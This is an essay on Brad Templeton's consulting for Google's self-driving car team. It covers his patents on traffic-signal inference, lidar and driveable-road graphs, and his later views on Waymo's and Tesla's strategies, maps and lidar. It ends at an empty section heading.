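# Brad Templeton's consulting for Google's self-driving car project

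## How Templeton joined Google's car team, and on what terms

Brad Templeton, a Canadian software developer, internet entrepreneur and writer, became a consultant to Google's self-driving car team around the start of 2011. Google had started the team in 2009 under the internal name Project Chauffeur, and in December 2016 its parent company, Alphabet, made it a separate company called Waymo. Templeton worked under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders have to piece together his role from his announcement at the start, the patents that name him as an inventor, and his later writing.

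Templeton came to cars from software and online publishing. He wrote packaged programs for early microcomputers, helped build Usenet (a discussion network older than the web) and founded ClariNet, which published an electronic newspaper over the internet. From 2000 to 2010 he chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, which now lists him as chairman emeritus. When he stepped down as chairman, he wrote in *Announcement by Brad Templeton* that he would stay on the board, look again at commercial ventures and keep trying to become a "leading evangelist" for robotic transportation. By then he had been writing steadily about the subject for about three years, usually using his own word for a self-driving car, "robocar".

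### The project in October 2010

Google made the project public on 9 October 2010. Its leader was Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Chris Urmson came from the Carnegie Mellon team that won DARPA's city-driving contest in 2007. Anthony Levandowski had already built a self-driving Prius and ridden in it around San Francisco and Oakland. Carnegie Mellon (2010) counted roughly 15 people on the team, eight of them with ties to the university, and a fleet of seven Toyota Priuses and an Audi TT. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car*, a tiny Berkeley firm called 510 Systems largely built the technology, and Google bought the firm in the autumn of 2011 without announcing it.

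The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010) that the cars had covered 140,000 miles on California roads, including Hollywood Boulevard and the Pacific Coast Highway. The cars always carried a safety driver, who was a trained employee ready to take over, and a colleague who watched the computer systems on a laptop. Google told its safety drivers to step in whenever they felt any risk, so an intervention did not mean that the car was about to fail. In *Google robocar breakthrough*, a blog post from that weekend, Templeton gave the example of a cyclist who ran a red light during a New York Times reporter's ride. The safety driver took over, but the sensor records later showed that the car had detected the bicycle, and the team expected that the car would have avoided it.

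Accounts differ on the most striking figure of that week, 1,000 miles without intervention. Templeton took it to mean one unbroken stretch. CBS News, in *Robot Cars Invade Calif., on Orders From Google*, and Carnegie Mellon both gave it as a total for the fleet, which would be a much weaker result because it would be under one per cent of the miles driven.

Templeton explained how the cars worked in *Google Robocars*, an article he wrote before he joined the team, though he already knew some of its members. A person first drove a car with a robocar's sensors along each road, and Google's data centres turned the recordings into a map accurate to a centimetre, showing every lane marker, kerb, sign, tree and street light. A self-driving car could later use the map to work out very precisely where it was on that road. GPS made this faster, but the car did not depend on it. The car used cameras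 and lidar to detect things that moved or changed, such as traffic signals, jaywalkers and other drivers running red lights. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Google also said that manually driven vehicles collected the map data, as The Next Web reported in *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010).

Templeton did not think having to drive every road first was a large burden. He worried more about roads that had changed since. Construction, a detour, a new sign or a police officer redirecting traffic could leave the car with a map that no longer matched the street. He did not expect the car to hit anything, but he feared it would be unsure of its route or, worse, drive somewhere it shouldn't. The occupant would then have to decide what to do, at least in the first car to encounter the change. That would not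 work if the car were empty or were a taxi carrying a drunk passenger.

### What he was already arguing

Templeton was making the case for robocars by May 2006, when he predicted in *Self driving cars, and sooner than we think* that they would beat other new forms of transport because they could drive among today's drivers without new infrastructure. He had once been a fan of personal rapid transit, in which small automated vehicles run non-stop between stations, but in *PRT obsoleted by robocars* (2008) he argued that robocars had made the idea nearly obsolete. When a reader proposed in 2009 that robocars should have their own roads, Templeton replied under his post *Robocars* (2008) that nobody would build the lanes without the cars or buy the cars without the lanes, so engineers had to make cars "much safer than humans on today's roads".

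Templeton also took an early interest in what empty cars could do. The 2006 post describes cars that park themselves, fetch friends from the airport and earn money as taxis while their owners are busy. In a comment that November, he expected many people to stop owning cars and borrow small electric ones instead, since a car that drives itself to a charger no longer needs a long range. He expanded these ideas into a 33,000-word online book, which he launched in July 2008 with the post *Robocars are the future*. Its main chapter, *The Implications of Robot Cars and Taxis*, has the fullest account of the robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers on demand. Templeton kept revising that chapter until at least 2014, so the dated posts are better evidence of what he thought before he joined Google's team. They contain the main idea and some of its difficulties. In the comments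 on the July 2008 post, he worried that robotaxi companies would insist on knowing who their passengers were, and suggested that an insurer could vouch for a rider without giving a name.

Templeton was open to intermediate steps toward fully self-driving cars. In 2006 he wrote that the first generation would "probably" be semi-automatic, with the car driving on the highway and the owner driving to and from it. By autumn 2007, in *Is robot delivery on the roadmap for self-driving cars?*, he favoured starting with delivery robots, because a robot with no passenger needs no crumple zones and can travel slowly. *The Whistlecar Vision* described another intermediate step, the "whistlecar", which people still drive but which delivers itself to them empty. He expected manufacturers to sell cars that could drive themselves with a warning never to rely on it, and owners to ignore the warning. He did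 not object to this. Google later turned against designs that keep a human on standby, and so did he, so this is one place to look for the company's influence.

All of this writing deals with safety. Templeton wanted a public demonstration, the *School of Fish Test*, in which sceptics would drive into a swarm of robocars and try, but fail, to hit one. A reader objected in May 2010 that the best human driver could not pass such a test and that being demonstrably safer than people should be enough. Templeton granted that head-on collisions were too hard to include but defended much of the rest, arguing that a computer reacts almost instantly. In October 2010 he suggested a standard of a billion miles between fatalities and ten million between accidents. His book chapter *Roadblocks to robocars* gives the human rate as one death per 70 million miles, so his fatality target is about 14 times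 better than the human rate.

The same chapter contains Templeton's argument about delay. He expected that robocars would have bugs and would probably kill people. He feared that even if they killed 500 Americans a year, where human drivers had killed 45,000, society might still prefer human drivers, because people dread small risks they don't control more than large ones they feel they do. Courts could make things worse. Juries had been so ready to blame aircraft makers for small-plane crashes that Cessna stopped making small planes in the 1980s, and he thought the size of damages would matter far more to robocar makers than who was liable. His "mantra" in response was the number of people who die on the roads in each year of waiting.

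So if Templeton later defends robotaxis or complains that the public judges them too harshly, he did not necessarily pick up either habit at Google. The same can't be said of detailed maps, because his chapter treats sensing and interpreting the surroundings as the core problem and gives no role to a map made in advance. When Google showed its cars, he called the result a milestone reached by "a new technique" and admitted that it had come sooner than he had predicted.

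### The announcement of January 2011

Templeton announced the job in a blog post, *Working on Robocars at Google*, whose first reader comment is dated 29 January 2011. He said that he was a consultant on the project and neither set its policies nor spoke for it. He enjoyed writing about the technology, but he wrote, "I would rather be building it." He would be rooting for Google's team, but he hoped that others would enter the field and compete with it.

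A non-disclosure agreement covered all the work. Until Google announced more, Templeton would not write about the team's work or his part in it. He also expected to stop blogging in detail about some unspecified areas of technology, and sometimes not to cover rival teams' work because he now had a conflict of interest. One reader asked him to say what he had contributed once Google made things public. In a comment on 2 February, Templeton promised only to keep posting, at a lower volume, and added that he covered so many topics that readers "won't be able to guess what Google is working on" from what he left out.

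Templeton's role at the EFF posed a harder problem, because the EFF often had to praise or criticise Google. He wrote that while he was chairman, he had felt that working for such a company could be a conflict. He had since given up the chair but remained on the board, and he promised to recuse himself from any board decision about Google. If he became involved in Google's privacy or civil-liberties questions, he would declare his conflicts before commenting, as he said he had done in the past because of his long friendship with the company's founders. That friendship matters for judging his independence, because his closeness to Google began before the contract.

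His view of Google's record on privacy was mixed. He wrote that the company was logging "an immense repository of personal information", and recalled that he and his colleagues had criticised Buzz, its social network, and its initial policy in China, though he credited it with reversing that policy. He wrote that he could hardly name another company involved in as many issues that was doing as good a job, but he would not give it an "A", and he worried more about Facebook. The criticisms are specific, which counts in his favour, but the comparison is flattering to a new client. He also did not discuss the privacy of the cars themselves, though he had written a chapter on the subject in 2008.

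### When the work began and ended

Templeton's start date is uncertain by a few months. The disclaimer he later added to *Google Robocars* gives January 2011, which matches the announcement. But in *Google car is now Waymo*, from December 2016, he wrote that he had joined in 2010, when the project had just over a dozen people. January 2011 is better supported. In October 2010 he was still writing as an outsider, hoping for a ride later that week and guessing that Google was building the cars because enough people there found them "very cool". Conversations late in 2010 might explain the earlier date, but that is speculation.

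How long he stayed is much less clear. EFF's biography and the profile on Robohub's *Brad Templeton* page both say he "worked for two years on Google's team". The University of British Columbia described two years of advice on "strategy and future technologies" when it advertised a talk of his in March 2016. The three texts are so alike that they probably come from a biography Templeton supplied, and they should count as one piece of evidence. Two years from January 2011 would take him to early 2013. The fleet's total mileage more than doubled within that period. Google's *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* (2012) put it at over 300,000 miles in August 2012, with about a dozen cars on the road at any time and no accident under computer control.

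A post from May 2014 casts some doubt on whether Templeton left in early 2013. Google had just unveiled a small two-seat car with no steering wheel, and in *Google to custom make its own car with no steering wheel* he wrote that, "as a consultant to that team", he had been one of those urging Google towards such a car. A few days later he called Larry Burns, a former General Motors vice-president, a "fellow Google consultant". Both phrases suggest that he was still consulting, though either could refer to a job that had ended. He also wrote at the time, in a passage that Afflictor's *This Future Vehicle Is Not A Car* quotes, that he had no part in the specifics of the car's design. He may have left before the detailed work began, or stayed on without being closely involved in it.

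By March 2016 UBC was calling him a "former advisor". A booking agency's page, Speakers Associates' *Brad Templeton*, still lists him as part of the programme "since 2010", but this is sales copy, and Templeton's own page for event organisers, *Speaking on Robocars*, describes him only as part of the "early team". Neither he nor Google appears to have published an end date. The work stopped between early 2013 and March 2016, more likely early in that range if his own figure of two years is right.

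## What the patents show about his work

Patents are the most detailed public record of Templeton's work for Google. By the end of 2025, the US patent office had granted Google or Waymo 40 patents that name him as an inventor. Patent Leaderboard's *Bradley Templeton*, a page compiled from patent office data, lists 47 under his name, but seven are unrelated to cars. One covers meetings and phone calls, and the other six belong to ResMed, which makes breathing equipment. A second database page, Trea's *Bradley Templeton*, lists 30 patents granted between July 2016 and June 2025. These exactly match Patent Leaderboard's Google and Waymo entries for that period and include none from ResMed, so the ResMed patents may name a different Bradley Templeton.

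The figure of 40 overstates the number of inventions because the patents have only ten different titles. Patents with the same title form a patent family, meaning they descend from one original filing and share its description.

| Problem | Title (shortened) | Patents | First filed | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and intersections | Inferring state of traffic signal | 8 | 1 June 2012 | Peter Lombrozo, Eric Teller |
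| | Relationship between traffic signals | 8 | 19 September 2012 | David Ferguson |
| | Positioning vehicles at intersections | 6 | 6 April 2012 | Ferguson, Nathaniel Fairfield |
| | Intersection phase map | 2 | 15 March 2013 | Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Teller, Brian Cullinane |
| | Position logs of vehicles | 1 | 10 October 2012 | Eli Brandt |
| Sensing | Wide-view lidar | 7 | 26 September 2012 | Pierre-Yves Droz, Jiajun Zhu |
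| | Reverse-parallax analysis | 2 | (granted from July 2016) | Fairfield, Ferguson |
| | Uniform illumination image capture | 1 | (granted June 2015) | Droz |
| Where a car may go | Transportation to destinations | 4 | 28 September 2012 | None |
| | Limited destination ability | 1 | 26 August 2011 | Philip Nemec, Urmson, Fairfield, Levandowski |

Of the 40 patents, 25 cover traffic signals and intersections, ten cover sensing, and five cover where a car may go. These counts partly reflect how often Google and Waymo filed follow-up applications, so they are a poor guide to how Templeton divided his time.

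### Traffic signals and intersections

A detailed map can give the position of a traffic light, but the car still has to detect its colour. *Traffic Signal Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield, Urmson and Thrun, 2014), a patent application from others at Google that does not name Templeton, describes how to work out a light's position in three dimensions from two or more images. Templeton's five patent families mostly deal with cases where the camera has a poor view of the light or none.

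In *Positioning vehicles to improve quality of observations at intersections*, Ferguson, Fairfield and Templeton (2014) proposed moving the car to get a better view of traffic signals. The car uses a map that records how well it can see each signal from each lane and from different positions within a lane. If the left lane gives the best view of the next light, the car changes lanes when it is safe. Working out the views in advance also reduces the load on the car's computer at the intersection, where it is likely to be busiest.

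*Inferring State of Traffic Signal and Other Aspects of a Vehicle's Environment* (Lombrozo, Teller and Templeton, 2013) addresses the harder case of a light the car can't see at all. The car instead uses "surrogate data", which are observations of other things that depend on the light. In the main example, the car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the signal. The camera detects the truck's brake lights, and radar or lidar can confirm that the truck is standing still. The software compares this scene with a stored set of scenarios, infers that the light is red, and keeps the car stopped until the truck moves. In another example, the car can also see a truck crossing from the side, which suggests the cross traffic has a green light.

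The inventors list several ways to draw the inference, including a Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities. They give no figures, but Bayes' rule shows how such a calculation could go. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the hidden light is equally likely to be red or green, ignoring yellow. Suppose also that the truck would be standing with its brake lights on 95 per cent of the time if the light were red, and 10 per cent of the time if it were green, perhaps because of a queue beyond the intersection. Then:

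P(red | truck stopped) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

Now another truck crosses from the side. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 60 per cent if the hidden light is red and 2 per cent if it is green, so it is 30 times more likely under red. The odds on red were 9.5 to 1 after the first observation. If the two observations are independent given the light's colour, the odds rise to 285 to 1, a probability of about 99.7 per cent.

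If the truck stays still for longer than the signal should take to change, Lombrozo and colleagues have the car infer that the truck has broken down and move around it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one stopped truck in 100 has broken down, and that only one in 200 of the others would stand still for so long. The long wait then raises the probability of a breakdown from 1 per cent to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 67 per cent.

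The inventors propose a "fail-safe" rule because mistaking a red light for a green one can kill someone, while the opposite mistake wastes time. The car must not enter the intersection unless it sees a green light directly or other vehicles in its lane are going through. The second condition is less reliable because the driver ahead may be running a red light, so the inventors suggest extra safeguards, such as waiting longer or requiring radar and camera to agree. If a full signal cycle passes without useful evidence, the car can ask its occupant whether it is safe to go. Templeton had already written, about roads that have changed, that asking the occupant doesn't work if the car is empty or the passenger is drunk.

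Two other patent families use information from outside the car. *Use of relationship between activities of different traffic signals in a network* (Ferguson and Templeton, 2017) deals with a light that the camera sees badly because it is swaying in the wind or blends into the background. The car requests the state of other signals nearby, which may come from other vehicles, fixed sensors or the transport authority, and revises its first estimate using the known relationship between those signals and the light. *Intersection phase map* (Urmson, Templeton and colleagues, 2017) describes a server that pools reports from vehicles, phones and the signals themselves. The server predicts what colour the light will be when the car arrives and assigns the prediction a certainty based partly on how far the signal's timing has drifted from one day to the next.

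The remaining patent family on traffic signals addresses Templeton's published worry about outdated maps. *Use of position logs of vehicles to determine presence and behaviors* (Templeton and Brandt, 2014) proposes collecting position records from phones and GPS devices in ordinary vehicles. If nearly every vehicle on one approach stops briefly, there is probably a stop sign. If some wait a long time and others drive straight through, there is probably a traffic light. A sudden change in the pattern can reveal a new or relocated sign before a mapping car visits. Google's patent also covers signals that lose power, which leads drivers to start treating the intersection as an all-way stop.

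### Sensing

The largest patent family on sensing covers ways for a lidar unit to measure some areas more finely than others. A scanning lidar usually fires pulses at a steady rate as it turns, so it measures an empty stretch of road as finely as a distant pedestrian. *Wide-view LIDAR with areas of special attention* (Templeton, Droz and Zhu, 2016) describes varying either the pulse rate or the scan speed. In an example with invented numbers, a unit that turns 3,600 degrees a second and fires 36,000 pulses a second takes ten measurements per degree. Doubling the pulse rate or halving the scan speed over part of the scene gives 20 per degree there.

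The device scans in more detail at the edges of objects, at things that are moving or far away, and at anything that wasn't in an earlier scan of the same place. Checking against the earlier scan is another way to catch changes since the road was mapped. A laser can sustain only a limited average number of pulses per second, so if the unit fires above that rate in one region, it has to fire more slowly in another.

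The other two sensing titles concern imaging, and Patent Leaderboard lists three patents under them. Templeton shares one title with Fairfield and Ferguson and the other with Droz.

### Where a car may go

Templeton is the sole inventor of only one patent family, which concerns a car that can't drive itself all the way to its destination. Its central idea is the driveable graph, a map of the roads on which a car is approved to drive itself. Unlike the detailed map that the car uses to find its position, the graph shows only whether each road is approved. *Methods and systems for transportation to destinations by a self-driving vehicle* (Templeton, 2017; US patent 9,665,101) requires a test vehicle to observe a road and its surroundings with sensors or cameras before the road is added to the graph.

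In Templeton's own example, a woman parks at a bar and tells her car that she plans to drink. The car switches to a restricted mode in which it does the driving. When she comes back and asks to go home, the car checks the driveable graph and finds that her street is not on it. It then looks for places on the graph to stop near her home. It might choose the one with the shortest walk or the lowest average taxi fare, and it can take account of why she isn't driving. The car drives her there on approved roads, parks, and calls a taxi for the last stretch. It can call the taxi during the trip so that one is waiting when she arrives.

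If someone who has told the car she plans to drink decides she would rather drive herself, the car can first test whether she is fit to. It might measure the alcohol on her breath, give her problems to solve, or time her response to a command such as "hit the left turn signal". If she passes, the car lets her drive with its assistance. Templeton also suggests that the car could give her a token proving that she had declared her plan to drink. A bar could demand this token before serving her, much as it might ask for a designated driver.

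Only some of this is in the patent's claims, which define what its owner can stop others from doing. Every independent claim ends with the car parking and contacting a taxi, and the impairment test appears only in narrower claims that depend on those. The description, which can be broader than the claims, also allows for a bus, a walk or a night in a hotel. The patent office took more than four and a half years to grant the patent, and applicants often narrow their claims in that period to satisfy an examiner, so the lawyers may be partly responsible for the taxi's prominence.

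The patent assumes a privately owned car with a steering wheel, consistent with Templeton's 2006 prediction that the first robocars would be semi-automatic. But the car never relies on a passenger who is unfit to drive to take over where its approved roads end. It stops before that point and finds the passenger another ride. Templeton adds that a road may be too risky for unsupervised driving because of schools, crowds of pedestrians or poor visibility. Even on an approved road, he writes, the car might avoid driving itself if it has no data connection to call for help. This fits the cautious, heavily mapped approach that Google was already taking and that Templeton later defended.

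An older patent, US 8,688,306, describes restrictions on the passenger as well as the car. *Systems and methods for vehicles with limited destination ability* (Nemec, Urmson and colleagues, 2014) uses a stored profile for each user, which someone else, such as a parent, has filled in. The profile lists permitted destinations, the routes to them and the times when the user may travel. A child might be allowed to go to school between 7:00 and 7:30 on weekday mornings and nowhere else. The car identifies the child, checks the time, and makes the trip if the requested destination is on the list. If the child isn't allowed to travel at that hour, an emergency mode can still take them somewhere such as home, a hospital or a police station.

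A parent can also allow detours. The car scores each alternative route by a weighted sum of its extra length, its distance from the approved route and its travel time, and rejects any route that scores over the limit. If the user is old enough to drive and strays from the route, the car can display a warning, log what the driver does and where the car goes, or take over the driving. Whoever set up the profile can read the log.

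### What the patents leave open

Several of the patents Templeton shares with Urmson and Levandowski address detailed problems in perception and mapping, which shows that his work went beyond general advice on strategy.

The patents don't show who contributed which idea, except in the family where Templeton is the only inventor. US law requires a patent to name everyone who helped to conceive at least one of its claims, but not to record who did what. For example, the patent on limited destinations names five inventors. Its description allows a "law enforcement representative" to set a user's permissions, and lets the car log that user's movements. These features are surprising given that Templeton was a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and had worried about robotaxi companies knowing who their passengers were. He may have proposed them, objected to them or had nothing to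 do with them.

A patent is not evidence that Google built or used the invention. An inventor can obtain one without a working model, and lawyers draft the text to cover as much as possible. The description in the ride-home patent, for example, allows the vehicle to be a snowmobile or a lawn mower.

The filing dates are more useful, because inventors must have conceived what they claim by the time they file. Eight of the ten families have original filing dates between August 2011 and March 2013, which fits Templeton's own figure of two years at Google. Four of the eight fall in the three weeks from 19 September to 10 October 2012. But lawyers can file months after the work, or after a consultant has left. The last date, 15 March 2013, was also the day before the United States began giving priority to the first inventor to file, and many companies hurried to file before the change. That date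 therefore doesn't establish the month he stopped.

The patents don't clearly show when Templeton's work began either. The patent on limited destinations claims priority from two provisional applications, preliminary filings that secure an early date. They were filed on 5 and 8 October 2010, before Google announced the project and about three months before Templeton's contract. These dates don't confirm his later statement that he joined in 2010, because a full application can add both material and inventors to a provisional one, and he could have contributed after his contract began.

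The patents' grant dates are not evidence of how long Templeton worked on the project, because Waymo keeps filing continuations, which are new applications that reuse an old description and keep its original date but make different claims. The lidar family began in September 2012. Templeton, Droz and Zhu are also the inventors on an application from June 2016, and *Wide-view LIDAR with areas of special attention* (Templeton, Droz and Zhu, 2024) comes from one filed in June 2022. Ferguson and Templeton's 2025 patent on related traffic signals comes from an application that Waymo filed in January 2024, more than 11 years after the original. The inventors' names carry over without any new work from them, because the new claims still rest on what they first described.

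Later patents in a family let Waymo fit its claims to newer technology, but they add little time, because a US patent normally expires 20 years after the earliest full application in its chain. The most recent grant that Patent Leaderboard lists for Templeton, dated 30 September 2025, belongs to the family on hidden traffic lights, which began in June 2012. More grants may follow, since IPqwery, another patent database, listed a further application in his name as pending after it was published in February 2025. That application was filed in October 2024.

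## What he later said about Google's and Waymo's strategy

When Alphabet made the car team a separate company in December 2016, Templeton looked back on the project in *Google car is now Waymo*. He wrote that when he joined, a team of just over a dozen people had already done more complex driving than most rival projects could manage six years later. He counted Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, among those rivals. He said Google's lead was greatest away from highways. He also wrote that by 2013 the team had rejected designs with a standby driver, an ordinary owner who must take the wheel at short notice, while many other projects were still trying to make them work.

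Templeton gave no reason for the 2013 decision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, also rejects improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver. The list is consistent with the decision Templeton described, but it mentions neither 2013 nor the danger of an inattentive owner, so it doesn't confirm when or why the team made that decision.

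A likely reason appears elsewhere in Templeton's article. Waymo had said that it wanted to take people home after a night out, and he thought a drunk passenger was an especially hard case. The car can't let such a passenger take control, even if he wants to, and it can't drive as slowly as an empty car might, because people are impatient. A standby driver is no use either. Templeton was already working on this problem at Google. His ride-home patent, first filed in September 2012, has the car stop and call a taxi rather than give control to someone unfit to drive.

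Templeton had changed his mind about this. Before 2011 he expected the first robocars to be semi-automatic, and he did not object to owners ignoring a warning to stay alert. He credits the team with rejecting the standby driver but doesn't say that his colleagues persuaded him. He may have helped persuade them, since he later said he had urged Google towards a car with no steering wheel.

### Robotaxis or driver assistance

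Templeton had described cars that work as taxis in 2006, so he didn't get the idea of robotaxis from Google. He later argued that better driver assistance won't easily lead to them. In *Cameras or Lasers?*, an undated article, he explains that a supervising driver catches most of a system's mistakes, so a system that works 99 per cent of the time can be a useful product. Without supervision it might need to work 99.9999 per cent of the time, which means cutting its errors by a factor of 10,000. The percentages are illustrative, but they explain why good demonstrations didn't impress him. In *LIDAR (lasers) and cameras together*, a blog post from March 2017, he wrote that the last 1 per cent takes 99 per cent of the time or more. His example was Google, which had driven 1,000 miles of varied roads by 2010 and still didn't consider its car ready.

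He has applied the same test to Tesla. When the company started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept an employee in each car who could intervene. DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes Templeton's response that every robocar company had tested this way, and that Waymo had done so for a decade. Later that year, people saw Tesla robotaxis in Austin with nobody inside. In *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them. Are They Unsupervised?*, Templeton called driving without supervision "the biggest and hardest step in making a robocar", but doubted that Tesla had taken it, because someone could be supervising an empty car remotely.

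He explained the possible levels of human supervision by comparing the car to a student driver. An ordinary safety driver is like an instructor with a full set of controls, and Tesla's employee in the passenger seat is like one who can brake and grab the wheel. A remote supervisor has similar powers, but the controls respond slowly, so the student must be able to brake and pull over when told. A remote monitor can only press the brake, perhaps late. At the lowest level of supervision, the instructor sits in the back reading and gives advice when the student asks. Templeton thought Tesla was probably doing more than monitoring, because a photograph of its control room showed consoles with steering wheels and it had advertised for developers of remote-driving systems. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how Tesla used the consoles. He didn't object to remote supervision itself.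 He expected that Waymo had also watched its first empty cars, and thought it would have been foolish not to.

This case still appeared on his blog in late 2026. He wrote, in introducing a column on the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, that Tesla had not yet said it had watched its cars remotely, and that there were many reasons to think it still did. The same page has a summary, labeled as written by a language model, of *Tesla FSD V15 Offers Stunning Visualizations That Distract From "25x"*. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driver-assistance software, and Tesla had claimed that its new version was 25 times better on "critical interventions". According to the summary, such a large gain implies that the previous version was poor, and Tesla had not defined the term or published absolute numbers.

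There is a good case for Tesla's route. The company already sells cars with cameras, and its customers pay for the software while they supervise it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla trains FSD on data from those customers' cars. A robotaxi company has to pay for its own test miles. As a reader told Templeton in March 2017, an update could turn Teslas already on the road into robocars almost overnight if the software became good enough. Templeton accepted part of this case, writing that July in *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* that Tesla's fleet gave it "huge volumes of new data every day".

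In his reply to the reader, he thought it a poor bet that new software could make a three-year-old car competitive with one that had new software and new sensors, especially when the buyer's life was at stake. He added that Tesla's fleet data was limited to what its cameras could see, and that a robotaxi company could manage for years with a small network of roads. The first answer is the strongest, although it would be much weaker if the older cameras proved good enough. In a post from August 2022, after Tesla raised the price of FSD to $15,000, Templeton (2022) suggested that Tesla could profit from selling early even if it failed to develop the software. It could buy a company that had succeeded, "using LIDAR probably", and still refit its old cars at a profit.

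A national taxi service needs more than a large stock of cars. Understanding AI's *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* lists other requirements, including depots, support staff, remote operators, permits, and relationships with the emergency services in each community. The article notes that Tesla's plans had become more like Waymo's, with service limited to particular areas.

So far Tesla's approach has produced a smaller driverless fleet than Waymo's. Fortune (2026), citing the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker, reported in September that Tesla had more than 200 robotaxis without safety drivers aboard, while Waymo had more than 4,000. But Tesla's service was little more than a year old, and Google had started work in 2009, so Tesla's fleet could still grow faster. The figures also don't answer Templeton's question about remote supervision, because a car with no safety driver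 aboard may still be supervised remotely.

Waymo's case against driver assistance differs from Templeton's, which starts from the error rate that a car without a supervisor must reach. Waymo claims that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because people in the car may resolve situations that would otherwise expose its weaknesses. If that is right, even a very large supervised fleet would miss some of the most useful data. The argument also favors Waymo, which has the most driverless miles. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would benefit Waymo because of its head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove there is a faster way.

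### Maps made in advance

Maps are the clearest case of Templeton adopting a Google idea, although he did so in 2010, before he had any contract.

He made the general argument for maps in December 2014, in *Robocars driving when the map is wrong*. Software that can understand a new road well enough to drive it can also make a map of that road, so a car that remembers should always do better than one that starts from scratch. A map can combine several scans from different lanes, which helps separate parked cars from permanent objects. Data centres can process the scans for as long as necessary, while a car has to work in real time, and people can check the result. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that the road has changed, but he thought the cost trivial compared with that of building or maintaining the road. In 2017 he added that the founders of Google's team had worked on Street View,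 for which Google had already driven and photographed whole regions, so scanning every road did not daunt them.

In 2010 he had worried that a changed road could confuse a car that was empty or carrying a drunk passenger. By 2014 he was much less concerned, because the car's sensors would still detect cones and workers, and the only difficulty would be choosing a path. A passenger could point to the right one on a screen, or a remote helper could draw it. Only the first car to reach an unreported change would face the problem, because it would alert the others.

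Templeton estimated how often all of this would fail. He assumed that road authorities would have records of 99 per cent of construction zones before work began. Of the first cars to reach the rest, 10 per cent would be empty, and 1 per cent of those would have no data connection. The car would fail to find its own way in one case in 1,000. Multiplying these gives:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000001

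That is one construction zone in 100 million. He guessed that half of those cars would stop in their lane, which would happen in one zone in 200 million.

These inputs are guesses, and he invited readers to change them. More seriously, the calculation counts only cars whose software detects that it is unsure what to do. It leaves out a car that takes the wrong path without detecting any uncertainty, as happened when three Waymo cars entered an active freeway construction zone in 2026, according to another machine-written summary on his blog.

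Waymo still agrees with him about the value of maps. Its August 2026 list describes them as a kind of memory that the car uses alongside its sensors, freeing the onboard computer to process anything new, such as a detour. Waymo also says that maps give it a head start on validation, so its rider service can be driverless from the first trip. Templeton thought that relying on maps limited coverage, but that a taxi company could accept that limit.

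### Lidar and cameras

Templeton's blog post *Affordable robocars* compares cameras with lidar. It was online by June 2013, when a reader commented on it. By then he was a co-inventor on Google's lidar patent, first filed in September 2012. His time on the team could well have shaped his view, but he bases his argument on error rates and prices, not on anything he saw there.

*Cameras or Lasers?* distinguishes two kinds of error. A false negative is an obstacle that the system misses, which can be catastrophic. A false positive is a detected obstacle that isn't there, which makes the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. Within its range, lidar almost always detects an object as large as a pedestrian, even if it can't identify it. Camera-based software has to work out distance from flat images. This is hardest for a distant, stationary object straight ahead, such as a stalled car, because it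 barely moves against the background as the robocar approaches.

Lidar and cameras work well together because they can divide the job. In his March 2017 post, Templeton considered vision software that makes one mistake in 10,000 identifications. A car may meet thousands of obstacles an hour, so he thought this far too unreliable for deciding whether the road is clear. But if lidar finds the obstacles and the camera only has to recognise which ones are birds, the same error rate might mean one unnecessary stop every year or two.

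Templeton didn't accept that lidar was too expensive. Many teams were using a $75,000 unit, but he compared rejecting lidar over its price to writing off disk drives in 1982 because a five-megabyte drive cost $3,000. He argued that mass production would predictably make lidar cheaper, while nobody could predict when vision software would become reliable enough, so a team could start with lidar and switch later. In an article from about 2014, he forecast that nobody would sell consumers a car without lidar just to save its expected 2017 cost of under $500.

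Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and AI should be enough. Contrary Research traces his doubts about lidar to 2013 and reports that he repeated them in early 2025. In an article, Templeton gives the best version of this view, which is that driving without supervision requires superb vision software, and once Tesla has that, lidar may add nothing. He answers that most teams expect to build a safe car sooner with lidar and very good vision than with near-perfect vision alone. In the same article, he was too optimistic about the date, expecting the first consumer robocars around 2017 to 2019.

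He was also more open to relying on cameras without lidar than Waymo now is. He wrote that if cameras became reliable enough in the 2020s, alone or with radar, it would make sense to drop lidar to save money. In its August 2026 list, Waymo calls a mix of sensors "indispensable". Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued the same month that weak sensing limits safety well before a car becomes much better than a human driver. Another Waymo executive told Axios that in training, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed.

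That comparison is relevant evidence, but Waymo's list gives no figures for it and relies instead on more than 200 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars drove those miles with all three sensors, so they show that the combination works but not that cameras alone must fail. Templeton's more conditional position fits the evidence better.

### Waymo's pace and its leaders

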